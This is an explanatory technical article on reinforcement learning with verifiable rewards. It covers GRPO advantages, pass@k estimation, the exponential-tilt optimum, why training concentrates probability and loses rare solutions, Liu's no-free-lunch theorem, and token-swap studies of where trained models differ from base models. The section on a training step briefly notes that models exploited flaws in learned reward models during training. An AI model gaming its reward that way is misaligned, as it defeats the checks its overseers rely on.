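# How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards shifts a model's outputs, and what follows for unfamiliar tasks

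## Verifiable rewards, output distributions and repeated sampling

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several responses to each problem, the program scores them, and training makes responses like the successful ones more likely. Most of the problems come from mathematics and programming, where a program can check a response against a known final number or a set of software tests. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open language models. Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining into RLVR. With one attempt per problem, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

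The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on a second model that predicts which responses people will prefer. RLVR replaces that model with a checking program. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that this makes the reward less noisy. The difficulty is now that successes may be rare, and the model has to find them by chance in a very large space of possible responses.

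It is well established that RLVR raises the success rate of a single attempt. Three further questions are harder to answer. The first is whether the training adds new strategies, meaning ways of attacking problems that carry over from one problem to another, or mostly sharpens the model, concentrating probability on responses that were already likely under the base model (the model before RLVR). The second is whether this change worsens performance on unfamiliar tasks, where the favoured approach may be wrong. The third is how much of any such harm a user can undo by drawing several responses and choosing among them.

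### Probabilities over responses

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and the text so far, and a sampler draws one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(response | problem) = P(token 1 | problem) × P(token 2 | problem, token 1) × …

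The output distribution is the set of these probabilities, one for every possible response. Any particular long response is unlikely. If each of its 1,000 tokens has probability 0.99, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00004. A model can still be reliable because many differently worded responses reach the same correct answer. Its chance of success on one try is the sum of their probabilities.

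Temperature changes how the sampler uses the probabilities, without changing the model. At temperature T, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, the more likely token's probability rises to 0.94 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.67 at temperature 2. Low temperatures therefore produce near-copies of the model's most likely response, while high temperatures produce more variety but also more nonsense.

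The best temperature depends on how many tries the model gets. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that one of their smaller models did best at 0.2 with a single try and at 0.8 with a hundred. Temperature can also affect comparisons between models. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that base models got worse above temperature 1, while RLVR-trained models stayed fairly stable. They used 0.6 for both. They also limited sampling to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability at each position. This common practice makes some rare responses impossible rather than merely unlikely.

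### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of problems, and the current model generates a group of responses to each. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 problems with 16 responses per problem, sampled at temperature 1.

A verifier then scores each response, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of adding up all the primes below 20, where the verifier extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 77. For code, the verifier runs the submitted function on test inputs and checks the outputs, so it can accept many different correct solutions. For math, it checks only the final answer, so a response with two errors that cancel out earns full reward, while a sound derivation with a slip in the last line earns nothing. DeepSeek-AI added a second reward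 for putting the reasoning and the answer inside marked tags. It avoided learned reward models for these problems because it had seen models exploit flaws in such reward models during large-scale training.

Next, the training program compares each reward with the rest of its group. The result is the advantage, a number that tells how much better or worse a response did than the model's average on that problem. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek-AI used, response i in a group of G responses has the advantage

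A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is its reward and std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a group of 16, the formula gives these values:

| Correct responses out of 16 | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

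A single success on a hard problem leads to a large update, and so does a single failure on an easy one. When all 16 responses are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the group provides no signal. Some researchers drop the division by the standard deviation because dividing gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or almost never solves. Lambert notes that dropping it has a drawback. The single success in the first row would then get 0.94, barely more than the 0.75 for a success in the second, and rare successes may be what the model most needs to learn from.

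Finally, the optimiser changes the model's weights. It makes the sampled tokens more likely if the response had a positive advantage and less likely if it had a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so when a correct response includes a dead end that the model recovered from, the dead end is reinforced along with the rest. This weakness becomes more serious as tasks get longer, according to *GRPO without the maths* (2026), a practitioner's introduction.

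Only responses that the model samples earn a reward. If a model finds some approach once in 10,000 tries, the chance of it appearing in a group of 16 responses is about 0.16%. Its probability will still change, since the probabilities must add up to 1 and all responses depend on the same weights, but the typical training step does not directly reinforce it.

Two mechanisms keep the training steps small. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion within an update, which was 20% in *Tulu 3*. A separate penalty grows as the model's output distribution drifts away from that of a reference model. If the reference model stays fixed, the optimal solution under this penalty is an exponential tilt, which multiplies each response's base probability by an exponential of its reward and then rescales. But DeepSeek-AI set the penalty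 very low and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without keeping the model close to its starting point. According to Lambert, many recipes for reasoning models now leave the penalty out.

The other common algorithm is the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which *Tulu 3* used. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the eventual reward from each point in a response. It uses those predictions to compute a separate advantage for each token, so it does not need a group. The critic is usually about as large as the model itself, so *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which replaces the critic's prediction with the group average. The Chinese developer Z.ai has since returned to PPO for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, because its long agentic tasks split each attempt into a varying number of pieces, which made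 group averages awkward.

For ordinary mathematics problems, the choice of algorithm seems to matter less than whether the model is trained at all. Yue and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model with six algorithms. On held-out competition problems, the base model solved 10.2% at the first attempt, and the six trained versions solved between 23.8% and 28.1%.

### Success over many attempts

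A single-attempt score cannot distinguish a problem that a model solves occasionally from one that it essentially never solves. For that, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent responses to a problem is correct, averaged over all the problems in a test. If a model has probability p of solving a given problem on one try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves one problem with probability p = 0.01 per try and another with p = 0.0001, it is very likely to fail at both on a single try. Over 256 tries, it has about a 0.92 chance of solving the first at least once, but only about a 0.025 chance of solving the second. It would need nearly 7,000 tries for an even chance of solving the second.

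Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from samples. They draw n responses to a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. Chen and colleagues gave the estimator that has become standard:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k responses from the n samples that contain no correct response. With four samples, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct response, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. Substituting the observed success rate c/n for p in the first formula gives 0.44 instead. Chen and colleagues showed that this simpler estimate is biased, coming out too low on average.

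If none of the n responses is correct, the estimator returns zero, whether the true chance of success is one in a million or zero. When k equals n, the estimate for each problem can only be 0 or 1, so the last point on a pass@k curve depends on a single yes-or-no result per problem. Yue and colleagues plotted their curves up to k = n, with n usually 128, 256 or 1,024. On mathematics problems, a model may also guess a short numerical answer given enough tries, so they read a sample of the responses with correct answers to check whether the reasoning was sound.

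Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. For example, a base model might solve the two problems on a test with probabilities 0.3 and 0.01, and the trained model with probabilities 0.9 and 0.0001. Training then raises pass@1 from about 0.16 to 0.45 but lowers pass@256 from 0.96 to 0.51, because the trained model rarely solves the second problem even in 256 attempts. These numbers are invented, but Yue and colleagues reported real curves with this pattern. The crossover is the number of samples at which the base model's pass@k overtakes the trained model's.

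Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of a stated number of sampled responses is correct. Averaged over a test, it is the same quantity as pass@k, though *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses the term "average success rate" because "coverage" suggests that each problem is either solved or not. The definition has to include the number of samples because, as *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) observes, a model that gives every sequence of tokens some probability would reach full coverage with unlimited samples. With feasible numbers of samples, coverage varies widely. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000, while the Pythia models, which were trained on less code, solved none even with 10,000. A model's empirical support is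 the set of correct responses that are probable enough to appear within a realistic number of samples.

Solution coverage, a different measure, is the share of a single problem's valid solutions that sampling finds. If a puzzle has ten valid answers and a model gives the same one every time, its pass@k is 100% but its solution coverage is 10%.

All these measures assume that someone can recognise a correct response. Software tests and proof checkers often make that possible. Without them, a user has to rely on inference-time selection, which means drawing several candidates and choosing among them by a check, a vote or a score. A correct response then helps only if the method selects it.

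### Unfamiliar tasks

An out-of-distribution task differs from the training problems in some stated respect, such as its subject, its length or the rule it requires. The difference can be small or large, so it matters which respect is meant. *DeepSeekMath* counted every benchmark outside its two English training sets as out-of-domain, and its trained model improved on all of them. On one, a Chinese school mathematics test, the model's score rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. That test differs from the training sets in language and source, but its problems are still school mathematics.

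A hypothesis space is the set of candidate rules, programs or explanations that a solver must search to find the right one. For someone who has lost their keys, it is all the places where the keys could be. At home, they find the keys on most days by trying the coat pocket and then the hall table, and this habit gets stronger each time it works. Looking for the keys in a rented holiday house is an out-of-distribution task. The keys could be in any of a hundred places, and looking in the coat pocket twenty times is no more likely to find them than looking once.

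## Why reward concentrates probability

One training step makes rewarded responses a little more likely. In an ideal case, training would account for every possible response to each problem separately and reach the best output distribution. The model would then get better at every problem it could already solve, and its correct responses to a problem would keep the same probabilities relative to each other. Real training concentrates probability more than this, because it learns from small samples and uses one set of weights for every problem.

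### The ideal distribution

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives to response y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. A model that maximised reward alone could put all its probability on one correct response and lose nothing. With a penalty for drifting away from the base model, training instead maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where both sums run over all possible responses. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the trained model favours responses that the base model finds unlikely. The number β sets the price of moving.

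*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best π. The probabilities must add up to 1, and a Lagrange multiplier λ enforces this. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

r(y) − β (log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for log π(y) gives log π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Taking exponentials then gives

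π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the exponential tilt. It is the only optimum: *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) rewrites the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and the tilt, so every other distribution scores lower. The formula is much older than language models. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, control theorists derived it again in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

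When the reward is 1 or 0, the tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) by exp(1/β). At β = 0.25 this factor is about 54.6. A base model that succeeds with probability 0.01 has odds of 1 to 99, which become 54.6 to 99, a success probability of about 0.36. A smaller β has a far stronger effect:

| Base success | After the tilt, β = 0.25 | After the tilt, β = 0.1 |
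|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.996 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.9996 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.99995 |

Correct responses keep their relative probabilities because the tilt multiplies them all by the same number. If the 0.01 consists of one correct response with probability 0.008 and another with 0.002, they rise to about 0.284 and 0.071, still a ratio of four to one. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that as β shrinks towards zero, the tilted distribution approaches the base distribution with the wrong responses removed. Sampling from the base model and discarding the wrong responses gives that same distribution without training.

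A response with zero base probability stays at zero, because zero multiplied by any factor is zero. Wu and colleagues use this to prove that RLVR cannot discover a solution the base model never samples. They acknowledge that real models give no response a probability of exactly zero. A model's last step, the softmax, turns each token's score into a positive probability. They therefore work with empirical support, which includes only responses whose probability is above a cutoff such as 0.0001. The table shows that the tilt can still raise very low probabilities, since at β = 0.1 it lifts a success rate of 0.0001 to 0.69. The obstacle is that training seldom samples a response this unlikely.

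The ideal tilt raises the success rate on every problem that the base model can solve at all, so it raises pass@k for every k. It therefore cannot explain why a base model would ever overtake its trained version. The tilt can also raise entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability, although Wu and colleagues state that any RLVR update lowers it. Suppose a base model gives a probability of 0.99 to a single wrong response and divides the remaining 0.01 among a hundred correct ones. At β = 0.25, the tilt raises the combined probability of the correct responses to 0.36, which makes the distribution more spread out.

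### What a small group misses

In practice, training estimates the effect of reward from a handful of responses. A way of solving a problem that the model uses with probability 0.01 appears in only 7.7% of groups of eight responses, because 1 − 0.99⁸ = 0.077. If the model has no other way to solve the problem, the remaining groups contain eight failures and provide no signal. If the model also has a more common way to solve it, most groups produce an update, but they reinforce only the common way.

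Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, worked out how often this happens. Let μ be the model's success rate on a problem and τ the part of it that comes from some rare kind of correct response. The chance that a group of N responses contains both successes and failures, but none of the rare kind, is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance that the rare kind is absent. The other two remove the all-correct and all-wrong groups, which change nothing. With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, the result is 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. Very small groups often provide no signal, and very large ones usually include the rare response. The group sizes most researchers have the compute for lie in between.

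When training on a group of sampled responses raises the probability of the correct ones, other responses must lose probability, and some of those are also correct. Plyusov and colleagues prove in a simplified model that the total probability of correct responses can rise while the probability of the unsampled correct ones falls. They also simulated training on a distribution over 128,000 options, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of the correct options rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes most of it ended up on a small subset of them.

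Some of these losses should cancel out. A response with probability 0.01 appears in about one in thirteen groups of eight, and when it does, it is strongly reinforced. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) finds that an idealised version of GRPO leaves the relative probabilities of correct responses unchanged on average. But nothing restores those probabilities after a run of unlucky samples, and a response that has become rarer has fewer chances to recover. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows in a simulation that chance alone can concentrate probability on one of several correct options. Three equally correct tokens started with nearly equal probabilities, and within 300 steps GRPO had moved almost all the probability to one of them. Accuracy stayed high throughout, so a single-attempt score would not have revealed the change.

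Plyusov and colleagues tested whether group size matters in a real model by training Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems using five different group sizes. They also took a fixed set of correct responses that were unlikely under the base model and measured how much less likely training made them. The last column gives this as a drop in log-probability.

| Group size | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Drop for rare correct responses |
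|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |

Pass@1 rises steadily with group size, while pass@256 is lowest at a group size of eight, where the rare responses also lose the most probability, and then partly recovers. This pattern fits the formula, but it comes from a single model, and the larger groups used more samples per problem. The formula does not predict where the low point falls, because μ and τ differ between problems and change during training.

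### Why the most likely options gain most

Sampling noise is not the only source of concentration. To reach the ideal tilt, training would have to add the same amount to the log-probability of every correct response. An ordinary gradient step on the softmax scores adds more to responses that are already likely, because they turn up in more samples. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, express this for two outcomes i and j with probabilities p and advantages a:

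rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

If two correct outcomes have equal advantages and probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, the first gets four times the push of the second. The ratio of their probabilities then grows, so the next pushes are even more unequal.

With a KL penalty towards a fixed base model, the optimum is the tilt, which keeps the ratio at four to one. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable whatever penalty the training uses. Their argument does apply to the many recipes that omit this penalty, but even there the collapse slows as the model improves, because the advantage of a correct response shrinks towards zero when nearly all responses are correct.

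Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, examine the same effect in single tokens. The top-ranked candidate for the next token appears in the most samples, so correct responses reinforce it most often. Whether wrong responses shift probability back to the alternatives depends on which token is penalized. Lowering one token's probability raises the scores of all the others in proportion to their own probabilities, so the most likely alternative gains most.

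For example, suppose three candidates have probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the model samples the third one in a response that is wrong. A single large update penalizing that response changes the probabilities to about 0.83, 0.14 and 0.02. The second candidate loses probability too, although the response did not contain it. Penalizing the top candidate instead flattens the distribution.

The model samples the top candidate most often, so that candidate also collects many of the penalties. The overall direction therefore can't be predicted from the two rules alone, but Peng and colleagues measured it. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using groups of eight, and tracked the average log-probability of the top three candidates. The top candidate's average approached zero, which means a probability close to 1. The second candidate's fell below −8 and the third's below −10, or typical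 probabilities under 0.04% and 0.005%. Probability concentrated faster when they trained only on correct responses, and more slowly when they trained only on wrong ones.

These averages cover every position in a response, including the many where only one token makes sense. They show that the distribution sharpened, but not how much choice remained at the few points where approaches diverge. If that choice disappears, the effect on later training is large. When three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, eight responses contain an average of 2.4 different tokens at that point. When the probabilities are 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, the average falls to about 1.15. Most groups of eight then follow a single branch, leaving no alternative for the verifier to reward. In a toy problem with three successive choices, where six different paths earned the reward, GRPO eventually took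 one path almost exclusively.

### Gains on some problems, losses on others

Shifts in probability from one correct response to another cannot fully explain lost coverage, because a model can also lose coverage on problems that have only one correct response. Plyusov and colleagues trained a model to navigate mazes and accepted only one sequence of moves for each maze. Pass@k still dropped early in training. By the end, depending on group size, GRPO reached a pass@1 between 65.6% and 75.8% and a pass@256 only slightly higher, between 67.3% and 76.9%, because the model had become so consistent across attempts.

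A loss of this kind has to come from training on other problems. Liu (2026) proves in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that if every problem had its own set of probabilities and training followed the exact gradient, the success rate would never fall on any problem. In a language model, all problems depend on the same weights, so training on one problem can lower the success rate on another.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, describe the side effect of one update to a first approximation. Training on response y to problem x changes the log-probability of response y′ to another problem x′ by

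step size × advantage of y × similarity of the two gradients

The gradient for a response is the direction in which the weights must move to make that response more likely. Rewarding a response y also makes another response y′ more likely if their gradients point the same way, and less likely if they point in opposite ways. When y and y′ are correct responses to different problems, Nguyen and colleagues call this decrease in likelihood negative interference.

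Researchers sampled four responses per training problem from the base model and tracked the probability of the correct ones during training. That probability fell steadily, and on four benchmarks the size of the decline correlated with falls in pass@128. This evidence is indirect, because the same decline would appear if the model had switched to other correct responses to the same problems. Clipping did not prevent the decline. The share of tokens whose probability moved outside the permitted range stayed stable on the training batch but kept growing on the tracked responses.

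*ReSI-Math* (2026) offers more direct evidence from small models trained on one problem at a time. Retraining a model on one problem raised its successes on that problem from 11 out of 16 to 16 out of 16. Its successes on a related family of problems, which it had already mastered, fell from 64 out of 64 to 23 out of 64. Its score on a broader set of problems fell only from 78.1 to 75.0, so most of the damage was on problems similar to the one it practised. Hundreds of updates on a single problem is an extreme schedule, since ordinary batches mix many problems. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that interference can also run in either direction between easy and hard problems. Ordinary RLVR improves performance on easy problems and hinders learning on hard ones, while pushing the model to learn the hard ones can make it forget the easy ones.

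Problems may share a whole strategy. Qwen2.5-Math models can reason by writing code or in ordinary language. Nguyen and colleagues found that ordinary language was initially more accurate on their training problems, whereas code was more accurate on Minerva, a test of quantitative science problems. During training, the model gradually stopped using code on Minerva as well, and its performance fell on the problems it had been solving with code.

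### Two strategies

In Liu's model, each strategy has a fixed chance of solving each problem. The language model picks a strategy at random according to a set of weights, which are the same for every problem. Training multiplies each weight by exp(τf) and then rescales them all, where f is the strategy's average success rate on the training problems and τ measures how far training has gone.

Suppose strategy A solves 90% of the training problems and no others, and strategy B solves the remaining 10%. The base model picks A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. At τ = 5, training multiplies A's weight by exp(4.5), or about 90, and B's by exp(0.5), or about 1.6. After rescaling, B's probability has fallen from 0.2 to 0.0046.

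| | Base model | After the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of A | 0.8 | 0.9954 |
| Weight of B | 0.2 | 0.0046 |
| Pass@1 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Pass@100 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The trained model does better on a single try because it rarely tries B when the problem needs A. On the problems that need B, its success rate per try has fallen from 20% to less than half a percent. The base model needed four tries for a better than even chance of solving one of these problems, and the trained model needs about 152. Averaged over all the problems, the base model is already ahead with three tries.

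B earned reward, but it lost weight only because A earned more on average and the weights have to add up to 1. Further training is unlikely to restore B's weight, because on a problem that only B can solve, about 93% of groups of 16 now contain only failures. The loss is modest here because such problems make up a tenth of the total, but it would be larger on a task where they were common.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

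Liu uses "free lunch" to mean a change in the strategies' weights that raises the success rate on at least one problem and lowers it on none. The theorem rules this out under exclusive specialisation, which requires that every strategy be the only one able to solve some of the problems. The weights add up to 1, so any change takes weight from at least one strategy and lowers the success rate on the problems that only this strategy can solve. Any change that raises pass@1 therefore lowers the success rate on some problem.

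Exclusive specialisation is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The exact condition is that every problem can be assigned a positive value so that all strategies have the same total score. In the example with A and B, this works if each problem that needs B is worth nine times as much as each problem that needs A. With those values, changing the weights does not change the total, so a gain on one problem always comes with a loss on another. Liu also proves a version in which strategies may occasionally solve problems that another specialises in. With three strategies, for instance, the theorem holds if each has problems that it solves at least 90% of the time and that the other two solve less than 22.5% of the time.

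It is not enough for each strategy to be the best one for some problem. Liu's counterexample has three strategies with these success rates:

| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Problem 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Problem 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each strategy is the best on one problem, but strategy 3 is nearly as good as strategies 1 and 2 on the problems where they are best. If the model starts with equal weights and moves 0.05 from each of the first two strategies to the third, the success rate rises by 0.001 on problems 1 and 2 and by 0.05 on problem 3. Whether RLVR has to lower the success rate on some problems therefore depends on whether a model's strategies are more like A and B or more like these three, and the theorem does not determine which.

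A loss on some problem also doesn't guarantee that the base model will overtake the trained one. To show that it will, Liu needs a second assumption, that the problems the base model finds hardest are solvable only by strategies with below-average success. Training reduces the weight of all those strategies, so the hardest problems become harder, and those problems determine pass@k when k is large. If a generally successful strategy also works on the hardest problems, the loss can fall on other problems and the pass@k curves need not cross. The paper's subtitle, "Every pass@1 Gain Has a pass@k Price", leaves out both conditions. Liu tested the theorem on simulated cases and a few published results, but did not train a language model.

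The model also picks a strategy without regard to the problem, whereas a real language model's choice can depend on it. If a language model could always distinguish the problems that need B, it could use A on the rest and lose nothing. Real models probably lie between this and complete sharing, as the partial damage in *ReSI-Math* suggests.

More seriously, Liu's model leaves out learning. It fixes how well each strategy works, so training can only change how often the language model uses it. If training also made the steps within a strategy more reliable, as it seems to in the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, success could rise on every problem even if the language model used each strategy as often as before. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement cannot widen what a language model can solve therefore depends on the assumption that training adds no new skill.

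## Where in a response the shift occurs

Liu's model chooses a strategy in a single draw, but a real language model's approach to a problem emerges token by token. A token-by-token comparison shows that a base model and its trained version make nearly the same next-token predictions at most positions. The small share of positions where they differ accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. In the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, where a program can list every solution, variety also disappears mainly at the opening step.

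### Most positions barely change

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba took responses that RLVR-trained models had written and fed the same text to the base models. At every position they compared the two models' probabilities for the next token, using the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

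where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and log 2, or about 0.69, when they have no token in common. For example, if the base model gives two candidates 0.6 and 0.4 and training changes this to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.15. The researchers treated values above 0.1 as high.

The study mainly examined two trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B. One, SimpleRL, used GRPO with tight limits on each update. The other used DAPO, a GRPO variant that omits the KL penalty and lets a token's probability rise further in each update. On AIME 2024 problems, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, changed a much larger share of positions in the same base model, so further training does not always produce such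 sparse changes.

On average, the divergence is highest near the start of a response, falls through the middle and rises a little at the end, where the model formats its answer. Individual responses also have isolated peaks throughout. The same word can have high divergence in one position and low divergence in another. For example, "the" is among the most common tokens at high-divergence positions, but the divergence is low at most of its occurrences.

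The shift tends to be largest where the base model was uncertain about the next token. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, reports a rank correlation of 0.95 between the base model's entropy at a position and the size of the change there. Half of the total change fell on 5% of the tokens. That measurement covers only mathematical text, and DAPO also changed some positions where the base model had been confident.

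At high-divergence positions, training mostly re-ranked tokens that were already plausible under the base model. The trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. These unlikely tokens may still matter, since they were more common in the model that performed better.

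Training can also make rare alternatives much rarer while the divergence stays near zero. If it cuts an alternative's probability from 0.01 to 0.001, the divergence is only about 0.002, but a sampler needs ten times as many tries on average to find that alternative. The measure detects changes that affect a typical response, but it can miss the gradual disappearance of rare alternatives.

Most of this evidence also comes from Qwen models doing mathematics. According to *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), training on novel tasks made the wording of Llama and Gemma models drift in a different direction in each run, while Qwen models only sharpened behaviour they already had.

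### Swapping tokens between the models

To test whether the few large differences cause the gain in accuracy, the Alibaba researchers generated a response with one model but took the next token from the other wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. The first model then continued from the resulting text. They ran this cross-sampling in both directions. The table gives the results on AIME 2024, counting only swaps that changed the token.

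| Trained version | Main writer | Tokens changed per response | Writer's accuracy alone | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Trained model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Replacing a few dozen of the base model's tokens per response with SimpleRL's choices raised its accuracy to SimpleRL's level, and replacing a similar number of SimpleRL's tokens with the base model's choices erased SimpleRL's gain. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps allowed, so no single decision accounts for the effect. Most of the base tokens that led the trained model to wrong answers looked reasonable to a human reader, but they did harm because the rest of the response depended on them.

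In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared base and trained models that always take the most likely token. The trained model's choice differed from the base model's at 1% to 4% of positions, and at those positions it was on average roughly the base model's second choice. They report that substituting only those tokens reproduces the trained model's accuracy exactly. This is almost guaranteed, because a base model that takes the trained model's token at every disagreement ends up writing the trained model's response.

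Their second test, which is more informative, used the trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy was high. These positions made up 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens, but fewer tokens changed, because the two models sometimes preferred the same one. The method matched the trained model in one of four pairs, came close in another and clearly improved on the base model in the other two. A base model's uncertainty therefore helps locate the important positions, but it does not determine which token to write there.

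### The opening word and the later decisions

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gain comes from the first word. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, where pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then built a hybrid of the base and trained models. At each step, the hybrid compares the two models' most likely next tokens. If they differ, it writes the trained model's token, and if they match, it samples from the base model as usual.

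The trained model supplied about 4% of the hybrid's tokens, and the hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). The hybrid's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly as long as the trained model's, while the base model's averaged 3,248. On MATH-500, an easier set of 500 problems, the same method recovered 86.5% to 106.6% of the gain for three pairs of models, one of them from the Llama family.

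Every hybrid response to the AIME problems began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, whereas the base model more often began with "To". Zhang and colleagues therefore forced the base model to begin with "Alright" and let it write the rest alone. In a further control, they also replaced sampling with the base model's top token at each disagreement.

| Condition | Pass@1 (%) | Share of the gain |
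|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35% |
| The same, with its own top token at disagreements | 14.7 | 51% |
| Hybrid | 18.4 | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 100% |

The opening word accounts for about a third of the gain. The later replacements add another 5.2 percentage points. Most of that comes from the trained model's choice of tokens, since using the base model's own top token instead adds only 1.5 points.

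*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect of opening words such as "Alright" on mathematical accuracy to the text that models are trained on before RLVR. In part of the training data for Olmo-3-7B, an open model, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning. Starting the model's responses with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of the RLVR-trained version. RLVR had raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65.

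To confirm the cause, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that part of the data and retrained the model. The retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH-500 when its responses started with "Chicken", compared with 2.4% without the replacement. In a separate test, "Okay" nearly doubled accuracy when it started the first or second paragraph, but lowered accuracy when it started the third or a later one. They found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, which is consistent with the idea that the cue depends on a model's training data.

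The opening also affects what kind of response follows. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that changing only the first token, then sampling the rest normally, leads to continuations with different meanings. If training settles on one opening, it can therefore remove variety from the rest of the response. Other early decisions matter too. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), the main disagreements between a small base model and a stronger reasoning model fell on about 8% of tokens, mostly early ones involved in planning.

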